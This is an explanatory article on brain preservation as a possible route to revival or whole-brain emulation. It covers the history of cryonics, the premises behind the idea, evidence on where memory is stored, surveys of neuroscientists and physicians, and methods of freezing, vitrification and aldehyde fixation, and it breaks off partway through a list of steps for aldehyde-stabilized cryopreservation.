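# Brain preservation as a route to whole-brain emulation, and its place among existential-risk priorities

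## The argument for preserving brains

Brain preservation means stabilising the physical structure of a person's brain after legal death, with chemicals, cold or both, in the hope that later technology can revive the person. No existing technology can do so, but supporters argue that a brain that keeps its structure can be stored for a century or more until the technology exists. One proposed means of revival is whole-brain emulation (emulation, for short), a computer model that copies one brain's causal structure closely enough to behave as that brain would. Preservation also interests some people who work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, though their reasons differ from those of a dying person who hopes to live again.

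### Brain structure and the definitions of death

A neuron, or nerve cell, receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites and sends its own along a fibre called an axon. Neurons signal to one another at junctions called synapses, which differ in strength. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) estimates that a human brain has at least a hundred trillion synapses. The connectome is the complete map of a brain's neurons and the synapses that join them.

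Some writers use "connectome" more broadly, to mean more than the wiring. The Brain Preservation Foundation, which promotes preservation research and so has a stake in the subject, includes the types and concentrations of molecules that may store information at each synapse and inside each neuron. It thinks the wiring alone is probably not enough to hold a person's memories. The difference matters when someone claims to have preserved a connectome, because a brain could keep every connection and still lose molecules that govern how those connections behave.

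Legal death is not directly tied to any of this structure. Under the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a 1981 model law on which most American states base their own, a person is dead once circulation and breathing, or all functions of the entire brain, have irreversibly stopped. In practice, the moment also depends on the patient's wishes and the equipment available. A patient who has refused resuscitation can be legally dead while a doctor could still restart the heart.

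Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist and long-standing advocate of preserving the dead at low temperature, proposed a stricter criterion for death in *Information-Theoretic Death*. He counts a person as dead only when the structures that encode memory and personality are so disrupted that no technology could recover them, even in principle. Cremation meets that criterion, but a stopped heart does not, at least at first. Merkle compares a person whose heart has stopped to a computer that has fallen from a seventh-floor window. The computer no longer works, but the data on its disk survives, and someone could recover it with enough effort.

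Merkle bases the idea on three claims: a particular brain defines a mind, the brain is a physical object governed by physical law, and a finite number of bits can describe any physical object of bounded size. If these are true, a long enough digital description would capture a whole mind. Most of the dispute over preservation concerns two further claims that do not follow from these: that someone could extract the description from a damaged brain, and that using it would bring the person back.

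There is also no test for information-theoretic death. McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, some of whom are at the Brain Preservation Foundation and the European Biostasis Foundation, concede in the peer-reviewed article *Structural brain preservation* (2024) that nobody can currently say with certainty where the line between useful and futile preservation lies. They add that the answer may be a matter of degree, with part of a person surviving.

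### Suspended animation, cryonics and brain preservation

Suspended animation means stopping the body's processes in a way that doctors already know how to reverse. Surgeons do something like it for short periods when they cool a patient deeply, stop the circulation for up to about 40 minutes, and then rewarm the patient. Long-term suspended animation does not exist. As McKenzie and colleagues note, researchers cannot yet use cold to reversibly preserve an organ as large as a human heart or brain, let alone a whole body.

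Brain preservation does not require proven reversibility. Its practitioners try to preserve the brain's structure and leave the reversal to others, possibly centuries later. McKenzie and colleagues therefore call today's procedures "experimental", in contrast to "verifiable" preservation, which would demonstrably retain a person's psychological properties. They give two scientific reasons why verifiable preservation is out of reach. Neuroscientists do not know exactly which structures hold those properties, and at the time of writing nobody had published a procedure that reliably preserved a whole human connectome well enough to trace each synapse back to the neurons it joins.

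Their other reason is ethical. Future imaging may recover information that present microscopes cannot detect, so a strict standard today could turn away people whom later medicine might have saved. That is a fair reason not to refuse a dying person who wants the procedure. But it also makes it harder to judge whether the procedure works, since a defender can answer almost any picture of damaged tissue by saying that a better microscope might recover what was lost. McKenzie and colleagues recognize this danger, and they want researchers to test such methods of inference soon and to aim for preservation good enough not to need them.

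Cryonics is the older practice of preserving bodies or brains at very low temperature, usually without chemical fixation. Fixation uses aldehydes to link a tissue's proteins together, so that the tissue stops decaying and keeps its shape. It is standard for preparing tissue for electron microscopy, but it kills cells by every current measure, and conventional cryonicists have objected to it for that reason. *Chemical Brain Preservation and Human Suspended Animation*, an article from the cryonics provider Alcor, argues that chemical methods have to "kill" the brain to preserve it, because no current medicine can undo the links. Alcor aims for a procedure that keeps tissue viable and is eventually reversible, which would also shorten the time a patient spends in storage, exposed to financial and social upheaval.

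Advocates of fixation care less about viability because they think a cell that could never restart by itself may still hold a readable record of how it was built and connected. They see no use in a cell that has survived freezing if its connections are gone. Structure is the better thing to protect if revival depends on reading it or rebuilding it molecule by molecule, but Alcor's objection is decisive if revival depends on warming the tissue and letting it resume functioning.

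### How the idea developed

Robert Ettinger, a physics teacher from Michigan, started the cryonics movement with *The Prospect of Immortality*. According to the Cryonics Society, an advocacy group, he printed a short version privately in 1962, and Doubleday published the full book in 1964. Ettinger reasoned that dying is usually gradual, so a body frozen soon enough after the heart stops might be repairable in the future. In *The Iceman*, a profile of Ettinger, Jill Lepore traces his inspiration to a 1931 science-fiction story, "The Jameson Satellite". In that story, which bheater summarises in *Would you like to be alive in the year 5000 AD?*, cyborgs find a professor's preserved body after a million years and move his brain into a machine.

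Ettinger said little about how the repair would work beyond a hope for "fabulous machines". The engineer Eric Drexler proposed devices small enough to mend cells from inside. He connected them with cryonics in *Molecular Technology and Cell Repair Machines* (1985), a talk to a life-extension festival, and developed the proposal in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He argued that a preservation method should be judged by what future medicine will be able to reverse, so the failure of thawed animals to revive proves little, because nobody has repaired them. The book also proposed fixing the brain with glutaraldehyde and then vitrifying it, which means cooling it into a glass-like solid without forming ice. Decades later, other researchers developed a version of that combination, called aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation. Drexler guessed in 1986 that early repair machines would probably arrive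 within several decades, but forty years later they remain a proposal.

In *The technical feasibility of cryonics* (1992), Merkle presents cryonics as a way to carry a patient to the medicine of the late 21st or 22nd century. He accepts that freezing does damage that current medicine cannot reverse, and considers whether the laws of physics and chemistry would allow a future technology to reverse it.

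Emulation has a partly separate history. Hans Moravec popularised the idea in *Mind Children* (1988). Sandberg and Bostrom trace the first careful analysis to Merkle's 1989 technical report, which predicted that a complete analysis of the human brain's cellular connections was only a few decades away. In 1995 Eugene Leitl sketched a route from cryonics to emulation that involved preserving the brain by cold, dividing it into blocks less than a millimetre across, and scanning them.

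In May 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford held a workshop on the subject. Merkle and Leitl attended, as did Kenneth Hayworth, later of the Brain Preservation Foundation. Sandberg and Bostrom drew on the workshop for the roadmap they published the next year. They distinguish a simulation, which mimics a system's outward results, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of those results. To emulate a brain, engineers would have to scan it, turn the scan into a software model, and run the model. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that engineers could do this without understanding how the whole brain produces thought, provided they knew its parts and the rules by which those parts interact. They presented the roadmap as a first draft about a theoretical technology.

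The Brain Preservation Foundation, active since 2010, renewed attention to the preservation step. Hayworth proposed a prize for a method that could keep a brain's fine structure for at least a century. The Foundation does not preserve people or endorse any company. In answers dating partly from 2013, it said it remained sceptical of existing cryonics providers because none had published evidence that its procedure preserved the connectome to the prize's standard, even under laboratory conditions.

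### Repair or emulation

The proposed alternative to emulation as a form of revival is biological repair, which would undo the damage in the preserved brain and restore it to life, in the old body or a new one. Merkle described the most literal version in the magazine *Cryonics* (1994), which treats repair as putting the frozen brain's misplaced atoms back where they belong. To show that a machine could at least hold the necessary information, Merkle allowed 100 bits for each atom's position and 10 atoms of storage medium for each bit, or about 1,000 storage atoms for every atom in the brain. Since a brain fills a little over one cubic decimetre, the memory would fill a little over one cubic metre.

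The calculation shows that the task doesn't need an impossible amount of data. It leaves open how anyone would locate the atoms, and whether a damaged brain still contains enough evidence of where they used to be. After fixation, the repair machines would also have to find each artificial crosslink, tell it apart from natural ones and cut it. McKenzie and colleagues point out that enzymes in living cells already repair some crosslinks, so the operation breaks no physical law, but they call it impossible today and "quite far away".

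Supporters disagree about how distant revival is. The Brain Preservation Foundation wrote that revival would take no fundamentally new technology, "just refinement of existing technology". For emulation, it listed faster computers and electron microscopes, better preservation techniques, better algorithms, and better models of how the brain stores memories. McKenzie and colleagues, some of them from the same foundation, describe both routes as highly speculative and allow that the gap "may prove insurmountable". The more cautious judgement fits the facts better, because the Foundation itself admits that nobody yet knows how to read long-term memories from a scan. Learning to do so would take new scientific knowledge as well as better technology.

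### The premises

The case for preserving brains with a view to emulation comes down to six premises.

1. Memory and personality lie in lasting brain structure, and do not depend on uninterrupted activity.
2. Technicians can preserve that structure in people who actually die, with the delays and illnesses that real deaths involve.
3. Someone can keep the preserved brain intact until revival becomes possible.
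4. Future engineers can scan the brain and run the result as an emulation.
5. The emulation would be the person, or at least a mind worth having.
6. The effort does more good than other uses of the same money and work.

Premises 1 to 5 make the case for preservation as a way to save individuals. The plan succeeds only if all five hold, so its chance of success is the chance of the first premise multiplied by the chance of each later one, given that those before it hold. If, for illustration, each of these chances is 80%, the plan has about a 33% chance of success; if each is 50%, it has about a 3% chance. Someone can therefore find every step plausible and still expect the plan to fail, but a dying person with no other option might accept poor odds.

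Premise 5 contains two claims of different strength. For someone who wants to go on living, it matters a great deal whether the emulation would be the same person or only a close copy. Others might value the copy anyway. The Brain Preservation Foundation suggests that people who do not want to be revived could leave their memories to their families or to science. Sandberg and Bostrom separate these questions from the engineering. One of their criteria for success is an emulation that resembles the original brain more than any other brain and retains most of its memories and skills. They list consciousness and continuity with the original mind as separate criteria, then set them aside.

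If the brain were revived by biological repair instead of emulation, premise 4 would become a claim about mending tissue, and doubts about whether software can be conscious would no longer apply. Premises 1 to 3 would stay much the same, since either kind of revival needs a brain that still holds the information.

Premise 6 is a comparison, so someone can accept all the other premises and still reject it. Even a procedure that worked might save fewer lives than ordinary medicine for the same money.

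The claim that preservation lowers existential risk is not among the six premises and needs its own argument, which takes two forms. The first is that people who expect preservation to give them a chance of surviving death have less reason to hurry the arrival of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every mental task), and the delay leaves more time to make it safe. The second is that emulated humans offer a safer path to very capable minds than AI built from scratch, or help to make such AI safe.

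In 2022, 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, listed whole-brain emulation as a "potential highest priority area", according to the EA Forum's entry *Whole brain emulation*. The label is for problems that might prove to be top priorities after closer study. It does not automatically extend to brain preservation, since researchers could develop emulation from brains donated to science without storing anyone in the hope of revival.

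## Whether memory survives in brain structure

Preservation stops the brain's electrical activity, so any memory that depends on continuous activity would be lost. Short-term memory may well depend on it, so even a perfect procedure would probably lose a person's last moments. There is good evidence that older memories and personality survive a pause in this activity, but neuroscientists agree much less about which features of the brain store them.

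### Memory without continuous activity

The best human evidence comes from surgery under deep cooling, known as deep hypothermic circulatory arrest. The brain's electrical activity stops for a time, but McKenzie and colleagues report no major effect on long-term memory or personality. They also cite avalanche survivors whose hearts stopped in the cold and who did not necessarily lose their memories.

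Jeff Lichtman, a Harvard neuroscientist who maps the brain's wiring, describes a similar case in Harvard Magazine's *Mapping the Human Brain* (2024). A child falls into a frozen pond and brain activity stops for lack of oxygen, yet the child still has old memories after rescuers restart the heart. Lichtman believes that the wiring holds what a person has learned, and says, "I don't see what the alternative would be." The case is evidence against memory being a continuous pattern of firing, but it doesn't show that memories are stored in the wiring rather than in some other physical feature that survives the accident.

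Drugs that temporarily stop cells from making proteins disrupt a new memory if an animal receives them during training or shortly afterwards, but have no effect on recall if given six or more days later (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025, *What are memories made of*). New protein therefore seems necessary for forming a memory but not for keeping it, at least for a while. Because the drugs act only briefly, the result doesn't exclude storage in proteins that the cell already has and replaces slowly.

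The experiment closest to preservation involved *C. elegans*, a tiny roundworm. Researchers taught worms a behaviour, cryopreserved and revived them, and found that they still showed it. Natasha Vita-More conducted that study with a colleague. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* (Radomski and Vita-More, 2026), which she co-wrote, acknowledges that nobody has independently replicated it. The worm has about 300 neurons, compared with roughly 86 billion in a human brain. McKenzie and colleagues add that slices of rabbit hippocampus (a region important for forming memories) keep some correlates of long-term memory through cryopreservation, though a slice cannot show whether an animal would remember anything.

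In all these cases, living cells started working again on their own, which fixed cells cannot do. The evidence supports the claim that memory is stored in something lasting, but it does not show that a scan of fixed tissue would contain enough information to recover memories.

### Finding the trace

Neuroscientists call the physical trace of a memory an engram. In 2012 a team published a method for labelling the hippocampal neurons active while a mouse learns to fear something, and making those neurons respond to light. When the researchers later shone light on these neurons, the mouse recalled the fear. Other teams have since used related methods to erase a memory, link two memories, and create a false memory. By 2016 several leading engram researchers were writing of "a clear consensus" that the engram lies in specific assemblies of synapses.

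These experiments are strong evidence that particular cells and synapses matter to particular memories. But the researchers knew what the memory was because they had arranged the experience or designed the false memory. They found a way to activate it in a living brain, which is much easier than working out from the tissue what the animal had learned.

A March 2025 study from Scripps Research examined the physical trace of memory. According to the US National Institute of Mental Health's *Study Illuminates the Structural Features of Memory Formation*, the team permanently labelled neurons that were active during learning and reconstructed their connections by electron microscopy about a week later. SciTechDaily reported that these neurons had not gained synapses overall. The difference was in their multi-synaptic boutons, swellings on an axon that each form more than one synapse. Counting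 synapses alone would have missed it. The team chose the one-week point because it falls before the brain reorganises memories for long-term storage, so the study does not show what a memory looks like after twenty years.

Less is known at the scale of molecules. *Memory engram synapse 3D macromolecular architecture visualized by cryoCLEM-guided cryoET* (Lovatt, O’Sullivan and Ortega-de San Luis, 2025) describes the arrangement of large molecules inside engram synapses as unknown and presents a way to image it.

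### The rival candidates

Synapses are the leading candidate for where the brain stores memories, but neuroscientists have proposed several others. The proposals are compatible, so the brain may use several sites at once. Fixation should preserve most of the proposed sites.

| Candidate | What learning would change | Expected effect of fixation |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | Their number, size and receptors | Keeps their shape and position, and the receptors, which are proteins |
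| Excitability | The ion channels that govern how readily a neuron fires | Keeps the channels but stops the electrical behaviour |
| Molecular marks | Chemical tags on proteins and DNA | Probably keeps tags along with the molecules that carry them |
| Myelin | The fatty insulation around axons | Keeps most of it |
| Matrix around cells | A mesh of proteins and sugars, including the "perineuronal nets" around some neurons | Keeps the components but can change the volume of the space between cells |
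| Continuing activity | Patterns of firing and the electrochemical gradients behind them | Loses them |

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues expect aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation (ASC), which fixes a brain before cooling it for storage, to preserve the composition and distribution of proteins, fats, carbohydrates and nucleic acids. They cite a review by their co-author McKenzie. This expectation rests mainly on how aldehydes affect each class of molecule, since nobody can yet check whether a fixed brain still holds a memory.

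*Why do I believe preserving structure is enough*, an essay by someone who preserves brains, argues that fixation acts on so much of the cell that it probably captures whatever matters, including features that nobody yet understands. That is a reasonable argument for choosing fixation over a method that protects only selected structures. It is weaker as evidence that the information survives, because aldehydes do not directly link every molecule, and McKenzie and colleagues accept that fixed tissue in liquid storage loses some of those not directly linked.

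People can recall an old memory in under a second, even though recall involves brain regions that lie centimetres apart. McKenzie and colleagues argue that only electrical signals travelling through the connectome are fast enough for this, which also gives them a positive argument for the wiring. The speed of recall is stronger evidence about retrieval than about storage, because a change in a neuron's ion channels could hold part of a memory and still act through fast signals. Accordingly, McKenzie and colleagues judge a procedure by how well it keeps the "biomolecule-annotated connectome", the wiring with its molecules included.

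Dendritic spines, the small knobs on dendrites where many synapses sit, disappear from mature hippocampal neurons when the tissue is chilled. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues write that the spines return in the same places on rewarming. But the title of the 2004 experiment they cite, by Kirov and colleagues, describes spines that "proliferate excessively" on rewarming, so the tissue does not simply go back to how it was.

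If cooling also removes spines in surgical patients, who keep their memories after deep cooling, then the position of spines can't be the only record of those memories. Perhaps something else in the cell marks where spines belong, or perhaps they matter less than many neuroscientists suppose. Either explanation would make memory more likely to survive preservation, but would also make visible synapses a less reliable way to judge a preserved brain. Spine loss during cooling is also a reason to fix a brain chemically before chilling it.

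How much loss a memory can tolerate is just as unclear. McKenzie and colleagues are fairly relaxed about small losses, because many brain structures change over a lifetime while memories stay roughly intact, and because the levels of many molecules are so closely correlated that scientists could estimate missing ones from the rest. In Brain Inspired's *BI 227 Decoding Memories* (2025), a podcast recording of an expert panel, an audience member gave a reason for more caution, citing a lecture on Alzheimer's disease in which a loss of only 4% of synapses went with catastrophic memory problems. A panellist doubted that present brain maps are accurate to within 4%. The comparison with Alzheimer's is rough, since the disease probably does not destroy synapses at random and does other damage too.

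### What neuroscientists and doctors believe

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie set out to learn whether the consensus of 2016 exists. In *How likely is brain preservation to work*, McKenzie calls the basic premise of preservation "one of the most hand-wavy aspects of the field" and doubts how far the public should trust any one person's estimate of it. All three have a stake in the answer or links to people who do. Kendziorra is at the European Biostasis Foundation, McKenzie researches preservation and argues for it, and Zeleznikow-Johnston wrote a book in favour of it and advises the Brain Preservation Foundation.

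The survey was emailed to two groups between August and October 2024. The "engram experts" had published on the physical basis of memory, and 33 of the 273 with working addresses responded (12.1%). The larger group had abstracts at COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience, and 279 of 3,830 responded (7.3%). The experts were offered $75 and the others $20. Of the 312 respondents, 230 finished every required question. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which should have limited how strongly it attracted preservation enthusiasts.

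Among respondents, 70.5% agreed that long-term memory consists primarily of lasting changes in connectivity and synaptic strength, rather than molecular or subcellular details. Fewer accepted the claim that preservation depends on, which is that one specific, non-trivial memory could in principle be read from a static snapshot of a whole brain, molecules included. On that question, 45.6% agreed and 32.1% disagreed. When asked what else might be needed to read the memory, 46.5% chose recordings of changing neural activity. Respondents also disagreed about how detailed the snapshot must be. Most thought it could leave out atomic detail within molecules, but a majority wanted it to include the types and locations of at least some individual molecules.

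The survey then described an animal brain that technicians had successfully preserved with ASC and could store indefinitely. The median estimate of the probability that it would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories was 41%. Answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so few respondents seem to have held a view near the median, which is better read as a sign of a divided field than as a shared forecast.

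The median for a whole-brain emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memory was 40% if scientists had only general knowledge of how that species' neurons behave, and 62% if they had also recorded the activity of that animal's brain cells. Scientists can't make such recordings from a person who has already been preserved, so the lower figure is the relevant one.

The engram experts' median estimate for decoding some memories was 30%, compared with 50% for the conference group. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), but with so few experts, the survey could easily have missed a real difference. Respondents' estimates were not clearly related to how they rated their own expertise in memory. Respondents tended to expect their colleagues to answer much as they did, which suggests that many did not know how divided the field is.

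The survey also asked when someone would first emulate an animal of each of three species. The median answers were:

| Species | 10% confident by | 50% confident by | 90% confident by |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

Respondents chose from a fixed list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125, so the human date is less precise than it looks. The dates also refer to the first emulation of any member of the species, which need not come from a brain in long-term storage.

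The same three researchers, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, later surveyed doctors. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (2026) reports answers from 334 American physicians, 150 in primary care and 184 in other specialties. The researchers recruited them in October 2025 through Sermo, an online platform for verified healthcare professionals, and paid $28 or $43 for a survey of about 15 minutes. They excluded 41 attempts that took less than three minutes. This time the invitation's title revealed that the survey was about preservation after death, so doctors interested in the subject may have been more likely to take part.

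The doctors considered an elderly patient preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest, whose scans and biopsies showed intact structure down to the synapses and key molecules. Their median estimate of the probability that the brain still held a significant amount of the information for memory and personality, such that revival "may be technologically possible" one day, was 25.5%. This estimate excludes poor preservation, storage failure, and the possibility that nobody ever develops the technology or chooses to use it, so it is not the probability of being revived. When asked more simply whether preservation could allow some form of revival, 27.9% found it plausible and 47.0% implausible.

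Gizmodo's *Neurosurgeons Are Weirdly Optimistic About Cryonics for Life Extension, Survey Finds* reported a median estimate of 72% among neurosurgeons. The paper describes medians of roughly 20% to 30% across specialties. According to the paper, the sample was too small to compare specialties reliably, so the headline deserves little weight. Doctors who knew more about preservation gave somewhat higher estimates. Learning the science may have persuaded them, or those already sympathetic may have read more about it.

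The doctors were more willing to accommodate patients than confident that preservation would work. To improve preservation, 70.7% would allow a dying patient to receive an anticoagulant before death. For a patient who has chosen medical aid in dying, 44.3% thought it should be legal to begin the procedure before the heart stops, and 28.8% were opposed.

Surveys like these are useful for testing claims about what experts think, but they can't show which experts are right. The structural view of memory is mainstream among the neuroscientists who answered, though a substantial minority reject the further step to reading memories from a preserved brain. No respondent has seen a memory recovered from a preserved brain, so their probabilities can't be checked against past results, and some who agreed with the majority on synapses called their own answers "wild speculation".

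### Decoding a memory

A direct test would be to examine the structure of a brain that no longer functions and work out something specific that the animal had learned. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Aspirational Neuroscience Prize Overview Document* (2019) announced a prize to encourage such work. The Foundation said it also wanted to make neuroscientists aware that laboratory methods might already preserve the unique information in a human brain.

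The $100,000 grand prize is for the first decoding of a non-trivial memory, or another learned function, from a static map of synaptic connections alone. It was still unclaimed in December 2025, according to *Carboncopies Connect* (2025), the newsletter of the Carboncopies Foundation, a charity that promotes emulation and helps to run the prize. In November, the organisers had awarded four papers $25,000 each for progress towards it.

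A panel that Brain Inspired recorded at the same event discussed several possible experiments. The zebra finch was a favourite because it learns one song and keeps it for life. On the textbook theory, a chain of neurons in the HVC region fires in sequence like a timer and drives the neurons that control the song. If that is right, a researcher could trace the chain in a dead bird, predict the syllables and their lengths, and compare the prediction with a recording. One panellist suspected that the chain does not exist.

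In another proposal, researchers could train 10 or 20 mice to run the same obstacles in different orders, then try to predict each mouse's order from its brain's connections. In a simpler version, they would predict only whether a mouse had learned to turn left or right in a maze. Because that is a single bit of information, a correct prediction for one mouse could be luck, so the researchers would need many mice. An audience member thought that researchers could find the structural basis of a simple learned response in a fruit fly within about three months, but the panel doubted that this would count as non-trivial, and the rules did not specify what would.

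Checking the maps is slow because software makes mistakes when it traces neurons through millions of images, and people have to correct them by hand. One panellist said that 1.5 million corrections to the map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex had covered about 2% of the data. Another expected newer methods to cut the cost about a hundredfold. Even with cheaper maps, researchers would still need to know what each neuron represents, which in mammals usually means recording from living animals first. They also don't know how much two brains differ for reasons unrelated to what the animals learned.

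A success would be strong evidence for premise 1, especially if the brain had gone through a procedure meant for people. It would show that fixed structure can hold a learned skill or route, but not whether it also holds a person's childhood memories or temperament. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the memory might depend on something missing from the map, or it might be in the synapses but the researchers used the wrong model to read it.

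In late 2025 the two foundations were drafting example studies in several species, with simulated brains on which researchers could first practise their methods. The panellists guessed that someone would decode a non-trivial memory within about two to five years, though one said this depended on people starting to try. The moderator, Paul Middlebrooks, guessed it would take more than thirty years.

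## How brains are preserved

A brain begins to decay as soon as its blood supply fails. Its cells release enzymes that digest them from within, and bacteria start breaking down the tissue some days later. Cold slows both processes, and aldehydes nearly stop them. Both treatments also damage the brain, and preservation methods differ mainly in which damage they allow.

### Freezing without antifreeze

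The simplest method is to put the brain in a freezer, or in the vapour above liquid nitrogen, with no chemical treatment. The water in the tissue turns to ice. *Cryopreservation of brain cell structure* (McKenzie, Thorn and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 97 studies of unfixed brain tissue and attributed most of the structural damage to ice. Growing crystals push cell membranes aside or burst them. They also pull water out of nearby cells, which concentrates the remaining salts enough to make proteins clump. Molecules leak through torn membranes and drift out of place.

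Fast cooling does less harm than slow cooling because it produces many small ice crystals instead of fewer, larger ones, though it doesn't reduce the total amount of ice. Heat leaves the middle of a whole brain too slowly for fast cooling to work there. When researchers froze centimetre-thick slices of human brain between metal plates chilled with dry ice, most of their images showed no ice crystals. When another group froze half brains in one piece, even experienced people had difficulty telling the cells apart.

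Thawing adds to the damage, because small ice crystals merge into larger ones as the tissue warms. Even at −80°C, a common temperature for laboratory freezers, some enzymes may stay slightly active and the ice crystals slowly grow. The method's main advantage is that almost anyone with a freezer can use it.

### Vitrification with antifreeze

Cryonics providers generally try to prevent ice from forming in the brain. They pump antifreeze chemicals, called cryoprotectants, through its blood vessels, a process known as perfusion. They raise the concentration in steps until the chemicals have replaced much of the water. They can then cool the brain to about −130°C, where it solidifies into a glass.

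Vitrification works well in thin tissue. *Cryopreservation of rat hippocampal slices by vitrification* reports severe damage in frozen and thawed slices, but generally good to excellent structure in vitrified ones. The vitrified slices also kept a potassium-to-sodium ratio 91% to 108% of that in untreated slices, a sign that their cells still worked. But the slices were less than half a millimetre thick, so they could soak up antifreeze from a bath.

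A whole brain has to take up cryoprotectants through its blood vessels, whose walls let water out faster than they let cryoprotectants in. M22, a mixture used to vitrify brains, has about 100 times the osmotic concentration of blood plasma, so it draws water out of the tissue. McKenzie writes in *Honey, I shrunk the brain* that a brain perfused this way pulls away from the skull and loses half its weight or more. Practitioners currently take the shrinkage as a sign that the perfusion went well.

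Changing how antifreeze is pumped into the brain has only partly prevented shrinkage. In *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification* (2026), gradual loading reduced two mouse brains to about 45% of normal mass, and the researchers could get no response from their synapses. Pumping in the full-strength solution from the start left five brains at about 56%. The team then alternated the strong solution with one that let water back in. Repeated cycles kept the brains at normal size, but the brains swelled when the antifreeze was removed, so the team chose a compromise that left some shrinkage.

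Deep cooling can also crack a brain, whether it contains ice or glass. The outside cools before the inside, and rigid tissue cannot flex to relieve the strain. In a study that McKenzie and colleagues cite, blocks of brain larger than about 2.5 to 3 centimetres tended to break up in very cold liquid. Slower cooling reduces the strain, but apparently not by much.

### Whether shrunken tissue keeps its information

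Shrinkage presses the branches of neurons together so tightly that an electron microscope shows little but dark, crowded tissue. The Cryonics Archive's *Micrographs of Vitrified Brain* presents 43 images from the cortex of one vitrified rabbit brain as evidence of good preservation, and describes signs of dehydration but none of ice damage. Researchers can see synapses in tissue like this, but have been unable to trace individual branches through it.

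Defenders of vitrification can reply that squeezing a network does not break it. If the membranes are intact, the connections are still there, and letting the tissue expand could reveal them. Critics doubt that the membranes are intact. Aurelia Song, who developed aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation (ASC) and whose company Nectome sells preservation, argues in *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation* that there are many more ways to make a brain untraceable than to keep it traceable, so she would assume a brain is untraceable until someone shows otherwise. McKenzie worries that compression could hide torn membranes or areas where structure has washed away.

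The preprint *Ultrastructural and Histological Cryopreservation of Mammalian Brains by Vitrification* (Fahy et al., 2026) provides the most detailed evidence so far. Greg Fahy, who helped develop ASC, works at 21st Century Medicine, a company that develops cryopreservation methods. His team perfused rabbit brains with M22 for 60 minutes, vitrified and rewarmed them, and fixed them with the M22 still inside. They saw no ice damage, but the shrinkage obscured the anatomy.

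To see whether the shrinkage could be reversed, they perfused other rabbit brains with M22 and washed part of it out before fixation. The results depended on how much they removed:

| Concentration left in the brain | What the images showed |
|---|---|
| 5 molar | Tissue that McKenzie still considered quite shrunken |
| 3 molar | More normal-looking axons, and synapses with visible vesicles (the packets that hold signalling chemicals) |
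| 1 molar | Well-preserved synapses, but also what the team called "exploded" neurons |

The team blamed the exploded neurons on removing the antifreeze, M22, too fast, which lets water rush into cells that still contain it. They report that adding other dissolved substances to the wash prevents the damage even when all the M22 is removed, but they cite only unpublished work. The 3-molar images are the best in the preprint, and even there McKenzie could not always tell one large branch from two small ones. The abstract mentions vitrification for the fully shrunken brains but not for the partly washed ones, so the best images may show recovery from shrinkage alone.

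The human evidence comes from a 73-year-old man with terminal cancer who had agreed to donate samples of his brain. He had been short of oxygen for two days before legal death, and perfusion began three hours afterwards. The team perfused the whole brain with M22, took small samples of cortex, plunged them into liquid nitrogen and stored them for four years. Samples fixed at full M22 strength were badly shrunken, but had recognisable synapses and no obvious ice damage. Cells regained their characteristic shapes in samples that the team partly rehydrated.

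The researchers examined the rehydrated human tissue only with a light microscope, which cannot resolve the fine wiring. Small samples also cool much faster than a whole brain and are less likely to crack. The preprint concludes that human brains can be vitrified with most of their fine structure intact, but the results from this donor show only that enough antifreeze reached some of the cortex to protect small pieces of it.

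McKenzie, who has proposed aldehyde fixation for people hoping to be revived, calls the work a clear step forward that leaves the main uncertainties unresolved. He wants someone to trace the wiring in randomly chosen parts of a fully rehydrated brain, which is a fair test of the defenders' claim. The recovery of cell shapes makes wholesale destruction less likely, but a neuron can regain its general shape after losing many of its finest connections.

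Supporters of vitrification also point out that aldehydes distort tissue. Korogod, Petersen and Knott note in *Ultrastructural analysis of adult mouse neocortex comparing aldehyde perfusion with cryo fixation* that chemical fixation reduces the space between cells. The cryonics website Biostasis argues that the gold standard for preserving fine structure is cryofixation, which needs no aldehydes and cools tissue too fast for ice to form. But without antifreeze, cryofixation works only to a depth of about 0.2 millimetres, even under high pressure. A whole brain needs antifreeze, which causes the shrinkage, so images of well-preserved cryofixed specimens are poor evidence about the condition of cryonics patients' brains.

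### Fixation and storage in fluid

Brain banks usually fix a brain by immersion. A technician removes it from the skull and submerges it in a formaldehyde solution, which soaks inwards from the surface. The depth it reaches grows with the square root of time, so fixing tissue three centimetres down takes about nine times as long as one centimetre down. Fixing a whole human brain can take weeks or months, and its deepest parts may decay before the fixative reaches them. Refrigeration slows the decay, and filling the brain's internal cavities with fixative shortens the distance it has to travel.

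In *Preservation of cellular structure via immersion fixation in brain banking* (2025), Garrood, Thorn and colleagues were able to trace myelinated axons from one electron microscope image to the next in brains fixed up to 27 hours after death. They conclude that immersion fixation works in at least the surface areas of the brain. Myelinated axons are relatively easy to trace because a thick sheath marks their edges, but mapping a connectome also requires tracing the thin, unmyelinated branches where most synapses lie.

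Perfusion carries fixative much closer to every cell than immersion does. In laboratory animals, researchers open a major blood vessel, flush out the blood and pump in formaldehyde or glutaraldehyde, which begins to link proteins within minutes. But if a vessel is blocked, the tissue it supplies stays unfixed. McKenzie and colleagues recommend immersing the brain in fixative afterwards, since perfusion can miss areas even under ideal conditions.

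The technician can then move the brain to a storage fluid and keep it cool but unfrozen. Linked proteins form a firm gel that holds most other molecules in place. However, the chemicals in the fluid keep reacting with the tissue, and some unlinked molecules drift. Adding glycerol thickens the fluid and slows the drift. If the fluid later proved inadequate, a custodian could move the brain to cold storage.

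### Aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation

ASC combines the speed of perfusion fixation with the stability of glass. Its steps are:

1. Wash the blood out of the brain's vessels.
2. Perfuse the brain with glutaraldehyde to fix it.
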